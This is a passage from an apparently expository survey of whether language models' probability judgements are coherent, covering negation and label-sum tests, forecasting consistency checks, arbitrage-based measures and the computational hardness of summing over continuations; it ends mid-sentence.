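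Double negatives, another possible cause, don't appear to explain Qwen's errors. A model may misread "the label is not contradiction" because "contradiction" already means that the hypothesis is false, and "negative" in the medical items could cause the same problem. But Qwen was most coherent on these two labels, and leaving them out raised its average error from 0.293 to 0.385.

Jev also gives slightly different answers to identical requests. This noise would make even a perfectly coherent model's sums miss 1 slightly. Li and colleagues asked every question twice and estimated that noise alone would produce an average error of 0.013, about a fifth of Jev's actual error of 0.064. They also repeated 20 items with Qwen's first-token readout and estimated an error of 0.006, which is far too small to matter.

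The experiment does not control for paraphrase. Adding "not" changes a question's wording as well as its meaning, and a change in wording alone may shift a model's answer. Separating the two effects would require rewording "Is it true that the label is X?" without changing its meaning and measuring how far the answer shifts. An independent audit of Jev, which Li and colleagues cite, found negation errors no larger than the effect of such rewording.

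Their own data allow one comparison of this kind, because "not X" and "one of the other two" describe the same event. Jev's answers to these two wordings differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as its negation error, so sensitivity to wording could account for most of what looks like a logical failure in Jev. Qwen's first-token answers differed by 0.106, about a third of its negation error, which suggests that wording is not the whole explanation for Qwen. One pair of wordings is weak evidence, though, and in *Latent Coherence* some models remained incoherent even after a correction for rewording.

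### Three labels that sum to 1.14

Jev's errors on negation pairs are small, but its probabilities for the three labels of an item sum to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Since exactly one label applies, the three probabilities should average 1/3. Jev's average is 0.380, which is 0.047 too high. This excess is counted once in the sum for a statement and its negation but three times in the sum over the labels, which makes the second sum 0.14 too high.

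Jev's average probability for "one of the other two labels" was 0.624, when it should have been 2/3. On average, its probabilities were too high by 0.047 for single labels and too low by 0.043 for pairs, which is close to what shrinkage towards 0.5 would produce. But its average for "not X" was almost exactly right, at 0.674, so shrinkage cannot be the full explanation. Li and colleagues do not propose a mechanism, because TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture.

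Qwen's first-token probabilities for the three labels summed to 0.71 on average. Shrinkage towards 0.5 would push the sum above 1, so this model's errors do not follow the pattern that Zhu and Griffiths found.

Rescaling Jev's yes/no probabilities for the three labels to sum to 1 did not bring them closer to the probabilities it gave when asked which label applied, which always summed to 1. The average difference was 0.091 before rescaling and 0.096 after.

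### A near-perfect score for GPT-5

One published result looks like an exception. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 questions that 553 Americans had answered shortly before the 2020 presidential election, about whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states. They ran the model once for each participant and told it that person's age, gender, education and home state. The sum of GPT-5's probabilities for a Trump win and a Biden win in the same state differed from 1 by an average of 0.00004, compared with 0.248 for the human participants.

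This test was easier than the one given to Qwen and Jev. "Biden wins Ohio" stood in for "Trump does not win Ohio", so the questions contained no negations. More importantly, GPT-5 had its seven most recent answers in its context. Each run began with six questions, one for each candidate in each of three states. When the model answered the second question about a state, its first answer was still in the context, so it only had to subtract that number from 100. Imannezhad and colleagues included this window to imitate human working memory and expect its length to matter little, but they did not vary it. The result therefore shows that GPT-5 can keep two answers consistent when both are in its context, but not that its answers would agree across separate conversations.

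GPT-5 did worse on the conjunction rule. In 18.8% of its judgements about two results together, it gave the combination a higher probability than one of the results alone, compared with 58.5% for the human participants. It broke the corresponding rule for "A or B" almost as often. It hardly ever rated a combination above both of its parts. The count includes violations of any size, even one percentage point. Election results in different states are also correlated, so the correct probability of two wins may be close to that of the less likely win, and a small error can break the rule. When the experimenters reworded the questions to refer to the 2028 election, with unnamed candidates, the rate of conjunction violations fell to 12.9%.

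### Success and failure in OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested negation without showing the models their earlier answers. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked separately for the probability that things go well (the student passes) and that they don't. The 16 models replied with a whole number from 0 to 100 and a sentence or two of reasoning. No model's pairs summed to 100 on average. The average sums ranged from 7.7 points below 100 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 16.6 points above it for GLM-4.7-flash, and 14 of the 16 models averaged above 100. GPT-5.4, a later relative of the model with the near-perfect score, averaged 10.0 points above.

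Errors in opposite directions cancel in these averages, so individual pairs can sum to values further from 100. In one run of the exam scenario, GPT-5.4 gave 72 for passing and 20 for failing, which sum to 92.

Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive deviation as optimism, but their measure cannot support this. For a success probability s and a failure probability f, it is

s − (100 − f) = s + f − 100

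Swapping s and f leaves the result unchanged. A model that gives 70 to success and 40 to failure scores +10, and so does one that gives 40 to success and 70 to failure. A model that gives 95 to success and 5 to failure scores 0, even if the venture is hopeless. The measure therefore repeats the negation test, detecting whether the two answers add up to more or less than 100. The paper partly recognises this when it describes GPT-5.4-mini, which gave about 57 to success and 56 to failure on average, as inflating both rather than being optimistic.

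The benchmark also has 15 control items that state the probability, such as one about a course that admits 25% of applicants. On these, every model repeated the given number and the pairs summed to 100. The deviations appeared only when a model had to produce its own estimate. Their spread between models was nearly five times their spread across the six languages within one model.

Two smaller tests covered five of the models. In one, the models violated the conjunction rule in 0 to 10% of cases. In the other, the dose-response test, each series of scenarios gave steadily stronger evidence, such as a student doing more and more revision, so the probability should have moved steadily in one direction. In English, 28 to 33% of the comparisons went the wrong way. For Gemini Flash 3 in Japanese, 47% did, about as many as random answers would produce.

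Cho and Koshiyama present both as tests of the probability axioms, but only the conjunction rule follows from them. The axioms don't require that more revision improves a student's chances, so a coherent set of credences could deny it. The reversals show that the models weigh evidence unreliably, which is a serious weakness, but they don't show that the models' probabilities are incoherent. The low rate of conjunction errors is also weaker evidence of coherence than it looks. If a model gives A a probability of 70% and "A and B" 30%, an error of up to 40 points would not break the rule.

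### How to pass without committing to an answer

Some measures of coherence reward a model for giving low probabilities. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, demonstrate this with a measure that penalises a pair of answers only if they sum to more than 1:

violation = max(0, P(A) + P(not A) − 1)

A model that gives 0.1 to both statements has a violation of 0, even though the probabilities add up to only 0.2. The experiment tested four small models, with one to three billion parameters, on 204 logic problems. Each model judged whether a set of premises entailed a conclusion and, in a separate question, whether they entailed its negation. A verdict required a probability of at least 0.60 for one answer and a lead of at least 0.10 over the other. Qwen2.5-3B had an average violation of only 0.025, but it reached a verdict on 7.4% of the problems. TinyLlama-1.1B reached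 a verdict on 79.4% and had a violation on every problem. Mohammad and Hasan therefore recommend also reporting the sum P(A) + P(not A), which they call the commitment score, and the share of problems with a verdict.

However, "no" can be the correct answer to both of their questions. The premise "Ann is at home or at work" entails neither that she is at home nor that she is not. Many of the problems are left open by their premises in this way, and a low sum is not incoherent for them. Answering "no" to both questions is a mistake only when the premises settle the matter. By contrast, exactly one of "the label is X" and "the label is not X" is true, so giving both a low probability is incoherent, and the measure that Li and colleagues use counts this as an error.

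The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. The average amount by which a pair's sum exceeds 1, counting sums below 1 as zero, is half the total of the average distance from 1 and the average signed deviation. For Qwen's first-token readout this is (0.293 − 0.264) / 2, or about 0.015. For Jev it is (0.064 + 0.054) / 2 = 0.059. By this measure Qwen would seem about four times as coherent as Jev, although its average distance from 1 is more than four times as large.

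Even when errors in both directions are penalised, a model can pass every negation test by always answering 0.5, although this fails when there are three labels. Li and colleagues point out that a model could pass all of their checks without reading the item, by answering 1/3 whenever a question names one label and 2/3 whenever it asks about the other two. They therefore also checked whether the label with the highest yes/no probability was correct. It was in 63.8% of items for Jev and 56.3% for Qwen, compared with a third for blind guessing. GPT-5's election answers also depended on the question, with Trump on average 84 points ahead in Montana and 39 points behind in Michigan.

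### Probabilities from internal states

Researchers can also look for probabilities inside the network instead of in its reply. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. After the network processes a statement such as "Oslo is in Norway", the probe gives probabilities that the statement is true, false or neither. These three always sum to 1, so testing for coherence means checking whether the probabilities for different statements are consistent with each other.

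The test uses two statements, P and x, and the conditional "Given x, P". In the three-valued logic that Dies and colleagues adopt, the conditional has the same truth value as P unless x is false, in which case it is neither true nor false. The conditional can therefore never be more likely to be true than P. If a probe gives "Oslo is in Norway" a 0.80 probability of being true and "Given that Paris is in France, Oslo is in Norway" 0.85, the two probabilities are incoherent. For each combination, the researchers calculated the smallest root-mean-square adjustment that would make all nine probabilities compatible.

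Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the median adjustment was between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on whether the statements were about cities, medicines or the meanings of words. The probabilities were rarely exactly coherent, but most needed only modest changes.

These figures measure something different from Qwen's 0.293, although they look much better, because Dies and colleagues did not compare statements with their negations in this test. The rules for conditionals are mostly inequalities, which leave room for error, whereas the probabilities of a statement and its negation have to sum to exactly 1. Dies and colleagues also trained the probe for conditionals on labels from the same three-valued logic, so some of the agreement may come from the probe's training and not from the network. This problem is worse for another type of probe that Li and colleagues mention, because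 researchers train it to give a statement and its negation probabilities that sum to 1. A sum close to 1 would then not be evidence that the model itself is coherent.

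## Do models' forecasts of related events fit together?

Grading a model's forecasts usually means waiting for the events, which takes too long for a question about 2035. Questions about the past can be graded immediately, but the model may have read the answers in its training data. A coherence test avoids both problems by comparing a model's forecasts with each other. If a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the same presidential election, at least one forecast is too high, whoever wins.

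In 2023, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed consistency tests for systems whose decisions people can no longer check for correctness. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo failed simple tests such as negation. Most of their scores were linear, so answers of 0.5 and 0.6 for a statement and its negation counted as no worse than 0.89 and 0.01. Both sums differ from 1 by 0.1, but the second pair is stranger because its first answer implies odds of about 8 to 1 for the statement, while its second implies 99 to 1.

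### Ten checks

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, scored all contradictions on a common scale, the profit they offer a trader. At fixed prices a trader could repeat a winning bet without limit, so they imagine a market maker who changes the price with every trade. Someone who moves the price of a ticket from p to p′ gains ln(p′/p) if the statement is true and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is false, and a negative gain is a loss. The size of a contradiction is the largest total gain that a trader can guarantee. For a statement with probability a and its negation with probability b, this is

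V(a, b) = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the two roots are √0.20 = 0.447 and √0.30 = 0.548. They sum to 0.995, so V is about 0.01. The trader gets this profit by moving the prices to 0.449 and 0.551, which sum to 1. For forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, V is about 0.057, more than five times as large. Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if V was at least 0.01.

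Some questions came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and others were written from news articles. All concerned events after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o combined the questions into related sets, such as A, B, "A and B" and "A or B", and a model then filtered out sets with faulty logic. Most forecasters answered 500 sets for each of ten checks, one question at a time.

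The table gives the failure rates of o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on questions from forecasting sites. The last two columns give the correlation, across forecasters, between average violation and Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

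| Check | Requirement | o1-mini failures | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for a reworded question | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A entails B | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | P(A and B) lies between P(A) + P(B) − 1 and the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
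| Or | P(A or B) lies between the larger of P(A) and P(B) and their sum | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

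The paraphrase check controls for sensitivity to wording, which the Qwen and Jev experiment did not. o1-mini failed this check almost as often as the negation check, so sensitivity to wording could account for most of its negation failures. By contrast, GPT-4o-mini failed 43% of negation checks and 27% of paraphrase checks on the news questions, and its average violation was nearly three times as large for negation.

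The combined coherence score from all ten checks had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.62 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 for news questions. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be both more coherent and more accurate. They also correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and got 0.55 and 0.38. The combined coherence score therefore predicted accuracy only slightly better than an exam that doesn't test forecasting. The conditional check predicted accuracy much better, but with about fifteen forecasters and ten checks, some high correlations could arise by chance.

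### Correcting the forecasts

The trader's new prices are coherent, so they could serve as better forecasts. Paleka and colleagues used this idea to build a program called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it generates related questions, asks a model about all of them, computes the coherent prices and returns the one for the original question.

This procedure does not guarantee coherence, because each question gets its own set of related questions. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. For the original question, the program combines 0.5 with 0.6 and returns about 0.55, but for the first paraphrase it combines 0.6 with 0.7 and returns about 0.65. Repeating the correction on its own output narrows such gaps but multiplies the number of requests to the model. For a single question, one round using all ten checks takes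 49 requests, and four nested rounds take 49⁴, or almost six million. The experiments therefore used only a few checks, with GPT-4o-mini as the model. The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected for negation | Corrected for paraphrase | Corrected for expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed negation checks | 43% | 9% | 44% | 53% |
| Failed "and" checks | 20% | 65% | 12% | 5% |
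| Average violation, all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation fixed the negation violations but made much else worse, including accuracy. The other two corrections reduced the average violation and slightly improved the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy or results on the checks it does not target.

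The loss of accuracy is surprising, because a 2009 theorem by Predd and colleagues seems to rule it out. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) builds on this theorem, under which moving incoherent forecasts to the nearest coherent ones, measured by squared distance, improves the total Brier score whatever the outcome. For example, if the forecasts are 0.5 for a statement and 0.6 for its negation, the nearest coherent pair is 0.45 and 0.55. If the statement is true, the squared errors change from 0.25 and 0.36 to 0.3025 each, so their total falls from 0.61 to 0.605. If it is false, the total falls from 0.41 to 0.405.

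But when the statement is true, the error of the first forecast alone rises from 0.25 to 0.3025. The guarantee applies to the whole set of forecasts, while ArbitrageForecaster keeps only the corrected answer to the original question. If a model answers negated questions less accurately than ordinary ones, mixing in its answers to the negated questions would worsen the forecast that the program keeps. This would explain the result for negation, although the experiment did not test it.

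### The largest guaranteed profit

Checking pairs and triples of forecasts can miss contradictions in a larger set, as with the three dinner guests. Andrews and Sarkar test all the forecasts in a set at once. They record how the events are logically related in a grid called the incidence matrix, which has a row for each event and a column for each atom, or most specific possible outcome. An entry is 1 if the event happens in that outcome and 0 if it does not.

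Their example uses a stock's return on the next trading day, divided by the standard deviation of its returns over the previous 60 days. The atoms are four ranges of this scaled return, z. They asked about 14 events, but only the three below matter here.

| Event | Model's probability | z < −1 | −1 ≤ z < 0 | 0 ≤ z < 1 | z ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fall (−1 ≤ z < 0) | 0.4000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
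| Small rise (0 ≤ z < 1) | 0.3833 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Small move (−1 ≤ z < 1) | 0.8167 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A small move is either a small fall or a small rise, so its probability should be 0.4000 + 0.3833 = 0.7833. A bookmaker can buy a third of a ticket on a small fall and a third of a ticket on a small rise for $0.2611 in total, and sell a third of a ticket on a small move for $0.2722. If z lands in one of the two middle ranges, the bookmaker receives a third of a dollar and pays out the same amount. If z lands in an outer range, no ticket pays. The bookmaker's profit in all four cases is the difference between the two prices, which is $0.01113 before rounding.

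The three probabilities equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The prompt listed 60 past returns, so the model probably counted how many fell in each range and got two too many for the last question. If so, the contradiction comes from a counting error and has little to do with the model's views about the stock.

In general, let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, Mᵢⱼ the entry of the matrix for event i and atom j, and bᵢ the number of tickets that the bookmaker buys on event i, which is negative for a sale. If atom j occurs, the profit is the sum of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all events. The arbitrage profit is the best worst case:

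ℓ(p) = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

The limit on the total stake keeps the profit finite. Finding the best bets is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. It is easy to solve for a few atoms, but each added event can double their number. Dragonevskiy notes that testing a large set for full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

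The arbitrage profit is also the distance from the model's probabilities to the nearest coherent set. Half of the argument, that the profit can't exceed this distance, is simple. Suppose some coherent set of probabilities differs from the model's by at most d on every event. No bets can guarantee a profit at the coherent prices. Switching to the model's prices changes the cost of each ticket by at most d, and the total stake is at most 1, so the guaranteed profit is at most d.

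The other half treats the problem as a game. The bookmaker chooses bets, and an opponent chooses a probability distribution over the atoms to minimize the bookmaker's average profit. By the minimax theorem, the value of the game doesn't depend on who chooses first. If the opponent goes first, the bookmaker's best reply is to put the whole stake on the event where the model's probability differs most from the opponent's, which earns that difference. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that minimizes the largest difference, and this minimum is the distance to the nearest coherent forecast. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.01113 and lowering the last by 0.01113 makes them add up. Dragonevskiy gives a similar proof and credits the equivalence to work published between 2002 and 2015.

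By de Finetti's theorem, a set of answers is coherent if and only if the arbitrage profit is zero. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that when the profit is zero, no further test of the same answers could find them incoherent. Asking about more events could still reveal incoherence, since adding events can raise the profit but never lower it.

### Fifteen models, fourteen events

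Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, which gave 100 stock-days. The prompt showed the stock's last 60 daily returns without naming the company. Four ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "z falls below −1" or "z does not fall below −1". The models answered a separate request about each event, with no access to their other answers.

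OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the fifteen, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.002067. This is small but about 40 times what rounding to four decimal places could produce, and the profit was at least 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average of 0.1994. The profit measures the distance from a model's forecasts to the nearest coherent set, so on average, making Mistral's forecasts coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

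The most and least coherent models differed in coherence by a factor of almost 100, but the Brier scores of all fifteen models lay between 0.1966 and 0.2157. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy. The rankings by coherence and by accuracy still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

Part of this agreement follows from a theorem by Predd and colleagues, which shows that incoherent forecasts always contain some avoidable error. Mistral Small 3.2 had an arbitrage profit of 0.1994, so moving to the nearest coherent forecasts would have improved its Brier score by at least 0.1994² / 14, or about 0.003, whatever the stocks did. That is a noticeable share of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst models. Some of the models were also trained on data from after the test period, so they may have seen the outcomes.

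Coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A program that always gave each of the four ranges a probability of 1/4, and added these to get the probabilities of the other events, would have an arbitrage profit of zero.

### Events that span two stocks or several days

Andrews and Sarkar ran the remaining experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B, which received about 345,000 of their 365,100 requests. They chose it partly because an early look at other data suggested it was unusually coherent, so the effects could be larger or smaller in other models.

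In one experiment, the model received the returns of two stocks and answered the 14 questions about each. It also answered 16 joint questions, such as whether stock A's return falls below −1 and stock B's lands between 0 and 1 on the same day. Including the joint questions raised the average arbitrage profit by 0.0024, which is more than the profit in the basic test. Joint questions about several days also raised the profit.

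Some increase was to be expected, because more events mean more ways to be incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of equal size, each containing the four ranges for stock A and four joint events. In the linked sets, the joint events divided up a single range of stock A, so their probabilities had to sum to that range's probability. In the dispersed sets, each joint event belonged to a different range of stock A, so no such equation applied. The arbitrage profit was 0.00097 higher in the linked sets. A similar comparison for two days gave a difference of 0.0021.

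Overall, the linked sets for the two stocks used each joint event as often as the dispersed sets did, so harder questions cannot explain the difference between them. Only the linked sets could show that the model's answers violated the additional equation.

### Coffee, phone batteries and gut feelings

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on the coherence of forecasts for the same events. Andrews and Sarkar added a short personal remark to each question, for example that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Six of the seven remarks made the forecasts significantly less coherent, and the strongest increased the arbitrage profit about tenfold. The two remarks with the largest effects were that the user felt very optimistic, and that the user didn't know much about forecasting but guessed the probability was around 70%.

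The user's guess is a less clear case than the phone battery. The same sentence accompanied all 14 questions, so in one conversation the user gave a 70% chance that a return would fall below −1, and in another a 70% chance that it would not. A model that gave the user's opinion a little weight each time would produce incoherent forecasts across conversations, though its reasoning within each might be sensible. If it moved every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7, the probabilities of an event and its complement would sum to 1.04. This defence does not work for the coffee or the phone battery, because neither is relevant to stock returns.

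Giving the model relevant information had mixed effects. Stating how often past returns had fallen in each range made the forecasts more coherent, as expected if miscounting causes some of the errors. Telling the model to count the returns itself and then apply its judgement made them much less coherent. Naming the company increased incoherence slightly, and adding a news headline about it increased it a lot. A headline gives the model a reason to depart from the past frequencies, and the model has to make that adjustment separately for each question.

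Random variation between replies explains little of the incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar asked each question five times and averaged the answers. Averaging cannot raise the expected arbitrage profit, and it would have lowered it substantially if the contradictions came from random noise. The profit fell only modestly, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions.

Asking about all 14 events in a single request nearly eliminated the incoherence, leaving a profit about as small as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped, but pairing events that were neither complements nor nested made the forecasts less coherent. Sharing a conversation seems to help when the questions make the logical relation easy to see, as they did when GPT-5 gave the chances of Trump and Biden in the same state. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in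 *From Prompts to Posteriors*, also found far fewer violations within one dialogue than across separate chats. Andrews and Sarkar don't expect ordinary users to ask for complete sets of events.

### Beyond next-day stock returns

Stock returns are an unusual subject for forecasts because a model can reach a reasonable answer by counting the 60 past values in the prompt. Questions about wars or elections come with no comparable data to count, so GPT-OSS-120B's very small contradictions may be specific to this task. Even for stock returns, its average arbitrage profit rose to between 0.007 and 0.008 when Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years later.

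In other domains the contradictions can be much larger. Kotawala (2026), who studies systems that combine several model calls, gives an example in which exactly one of four outcomes must occur, but their probabilities are 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which sum to 2.50 instead of 1. The arbitrage profit is 1.50 / 4 = 0.375, almost twice Mistral's average, though one example doesn't show how common such cases are. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks that cover a wider range of topics, about events up to 2028.

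## Why is it hard to sum over all continuations?

Every forecast in these tests was a model's answer to a question. One could instead compute probabilities from the model's distribution over texts. For example, the probability that a news report dated 2028 goes on to mention a recession is a marginal of that distribution. Marginals computed from the same distribution and prefix cannot contradict each other, but they are hard to compute.

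### Cheap and costly questions

The chain rule gives the probability of a given text with little computation, and conditioning on a prefix only requires putting it in the prompt.

Questions about later tokens take a lot of computation to answer. In *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022) work out how many continuations such questions involve. In the table, V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary and K is the number of steps ahead. The last column uses V = 50,000, close to GPT-2's 50,257, and K = 20.

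| Question | Continuations to add up | For V = 50,000 and K = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the next token "rain"? | None, the network outputs the answer | 0 |
| Is the token K steps from now "rain"? | V^(K−1) | 2 × 10^89 |
| Does "rain" first appear at step K? | (V − 1)^(K−1) | 2 × 10^89 |
| Does "rain" appear exactly once in K steps? | K × (V − 1)^(K−1) | 4 × 10^90 |

There are 50,000^20 possible continuations of 20 tokens, or about 10^94. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

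A sum with many terms can still be easy. The probabilities of all 10^94 continuations add up to 1, which we know without adding them. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem et al., 2025) discusses the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love". If a model chose each token independently, this would be the probability of "love" in the last position. In a language model, the probability of "love" depends on everything before it, so this shortcut fails. The proof that no other shortcut works in general comes from the theory of counting problems.

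### Counting solutions

In the formula (v₁ or v₂) and (not v₁ or v₃), each variable is either true or false. An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if it makes the formula true. A computer can check an assignment almost instantly, even for a long formula. But each extra variable doubles the number of assignments, so 100 variables have about 10^30. Good programs often find a satisfying assignment without trying them all, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every formula.

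Counting the satisfying assignments is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any, since a count above zero means that at least one exists. This counting problem belongs to a class called #P (pronounced "sharp P"). In a #P problem, the task is to count the solutions, and a computer can check any proposed solution in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps in the check grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. The function 2ⁿ grows faster than any such power.

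A problem is #P-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in #P. Counting satisfying assignments is #P-hard. Most computer scientists believe no quick method exists for such problems, although nobody has proved it.

### A text that ends early

In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) turn the counting problem into a question about the length of a text. For any formula with m variables, they construct a language model with five tokens: 0, 1, two filler tokens and the end-of-text token. The model first writes m bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, which assign true (1) or false (0) to the variables. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model ends the text immediately. Otherwise it writes one of the two fillers, each with probability 1/2, and then ends the text.

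For the formula above, m = 3 and there are eight possible openings, each with probability 1/8.

| First three tokens | v₁ or v₂ | not v₁ or v₃ | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | false | true | filler |
| 001 | false | true | filler |
| 010 | true | true | end of text |
| 011 | true | true | end of text |
| 100 | true | false | filler |
| 101 | true | true | end of text |
| 110 | true | false | filler |
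| 111 | true | true | end of text |

Four of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so the text ends right after the third bit with probability 4/8 = 0.5. In general,

P(the text ends right after m bits) = (number of satisfying assignments) / 2^m

Multiplying this probability by 2^m gives the number of satisfying assignments. A fast method for computing the probability in every model of this kind would therefore also be a fast way to count them, so computing the probability is #P-hard.

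Each next-token conditional is either a constant or the result of checking one assignment, so a program can easily sample from the model and use the chain rule to calculate the probability of any particular text. The event is simple, since it depends only on the text's length. Its probability is well defined, but no known method computes it in a reasonable time for every formula.

Pachet and Roy use the same model to show that finding the most probable text is hard. In the example, each text that ends early has a probability of 1/8, while the others have 1/16 each because there are two possible fillers. If the formula can be satisfied, the most probable text therefore begins with a satisfying assignment. Finding this text is at least as hard as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied.

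### Why Markov models escape

In the simplest Markov model, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current token. Suppose that texts in the two-letter language are now 20 letters long, and that at every position the probability of a is 0.5 after an a and 0.2 after a b. The second letter is a with probability 0.38, as before. The third is a with probability 0.38 × 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.2 = 0.314, and the fourth with probability 0.314 × 0.5 + 0.686 × 0.2 = 0.294. Repeating this step gives 0.286 for the twentieth letter. There are 524,288 texts whose twentieth letter is a, but the calculation takes only 38 multiplications.

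This method, a form of dynamic programming, works because all texts that have reached the same letter have the same possible continuations with the same probabilities. We can therefore add up the probabilities of those texts and ignore how they began. Boyd and colleagues report that this takes about KV² operations. With V = 50,000 tokens and K = 20 steps, an ordinary computer can manage the 50 billion operations required.

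Dynamic programming can also handle conditions that take limited memory to check. To find the probability that b appears at least three times, we keep a separate total for each combination of the current letter and the number of b's so far (0, 1, 2, or at least 3). Pachet and Roy note that this works for any condition that a machine with a fixed number of states can check as it reads the text. Ending at a given length is such a condition, so the difficulty in the proof comes from the model. Whether the text ends can depend on all m bits, and there is no general way to merge the 2^m openings into a few groups that each give the same probabilities for what follows.

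For other conditions, the sum can be hard even for the simplest model. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) considers the probability that a text obeys a given grammar. If all tokens are always equally likely, this probability is the fraction of texts of the required length that are grammatical, and counting the grammatical ones is #P-hard for grammars in general. Some grammars are easier. For example, checking that brackets balance only requires keeping track of how many are open. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested a method for this condition on Markov-type models with two hidden states and texts of up to ten tokens. Its results exactly matched the sums over all possible texts.

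Real language models can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called the context window. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) that a model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens is therefore a Markov chain, whose states are all the possible contents of the window. But there are about T^K states, and dynamic programming has to keep a total for each one. For OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), they estimate about 10^9632 possible transitions between states. As long as a text fits in the window, every prefix is a separate state, so dynamic programming can't merge any of them.

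Most of these states are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates that only about T × b^(K−1) of them are meaningful, where b is the number of tokens that can plausibly come next. But even with b = 2, GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens would have about 10^621 meaningful states.

A transformer might still assign the same probabilities to continuations of many different prefixes, which would let a program merge them. Yang, Svete and colleagues prove in *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) that this holds for one idealised type, whose attention selects a single position instead of averaging over several. Such a transformer defines the same distribution as some finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, so dynamic programming can in principle compute the sum.

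However, the automaton can be enormous. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) construct a series of transformers of this type whose size grows only polynomially with n, their position in the series. The shortest text that the nth transformer accepts has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. An automaton needs about as many states as the shortest text it accepts has symbols, so for n = 10 it needs more than 10^308 states. These transformers accept or reject complete texts instead of generating them, and they were designed as extreme cases. They show that the calculation can be infeasible even when the number of states is finite, but not that a typical trained model needs so many states.

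### Filling a gap

Conditioning on later text requires the same kind of sum. Suppose a text begins with u and ends with v, and a passage y between them is missing. The probability of a particular filling is

P(y | u, v) = P(uyv) / Σ P(uy′v), summed over all possible fillings y′

The chain rule gives the numerator. The denominator is a sum of 50,000 terms if one token is missing and about 3 × 10^23 if five are missing. Comparing two fillings takes little computation because they have the same denominator, which cancels. We need the sum to find the probability of a filling or to sample fillings in the right proportions.

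A program that writes from left to right needs such sums at every step. Let A be the event that the finished text satisfies some condition, such as ending in v. Ahmed and colleagues give the correct probability of the next token as

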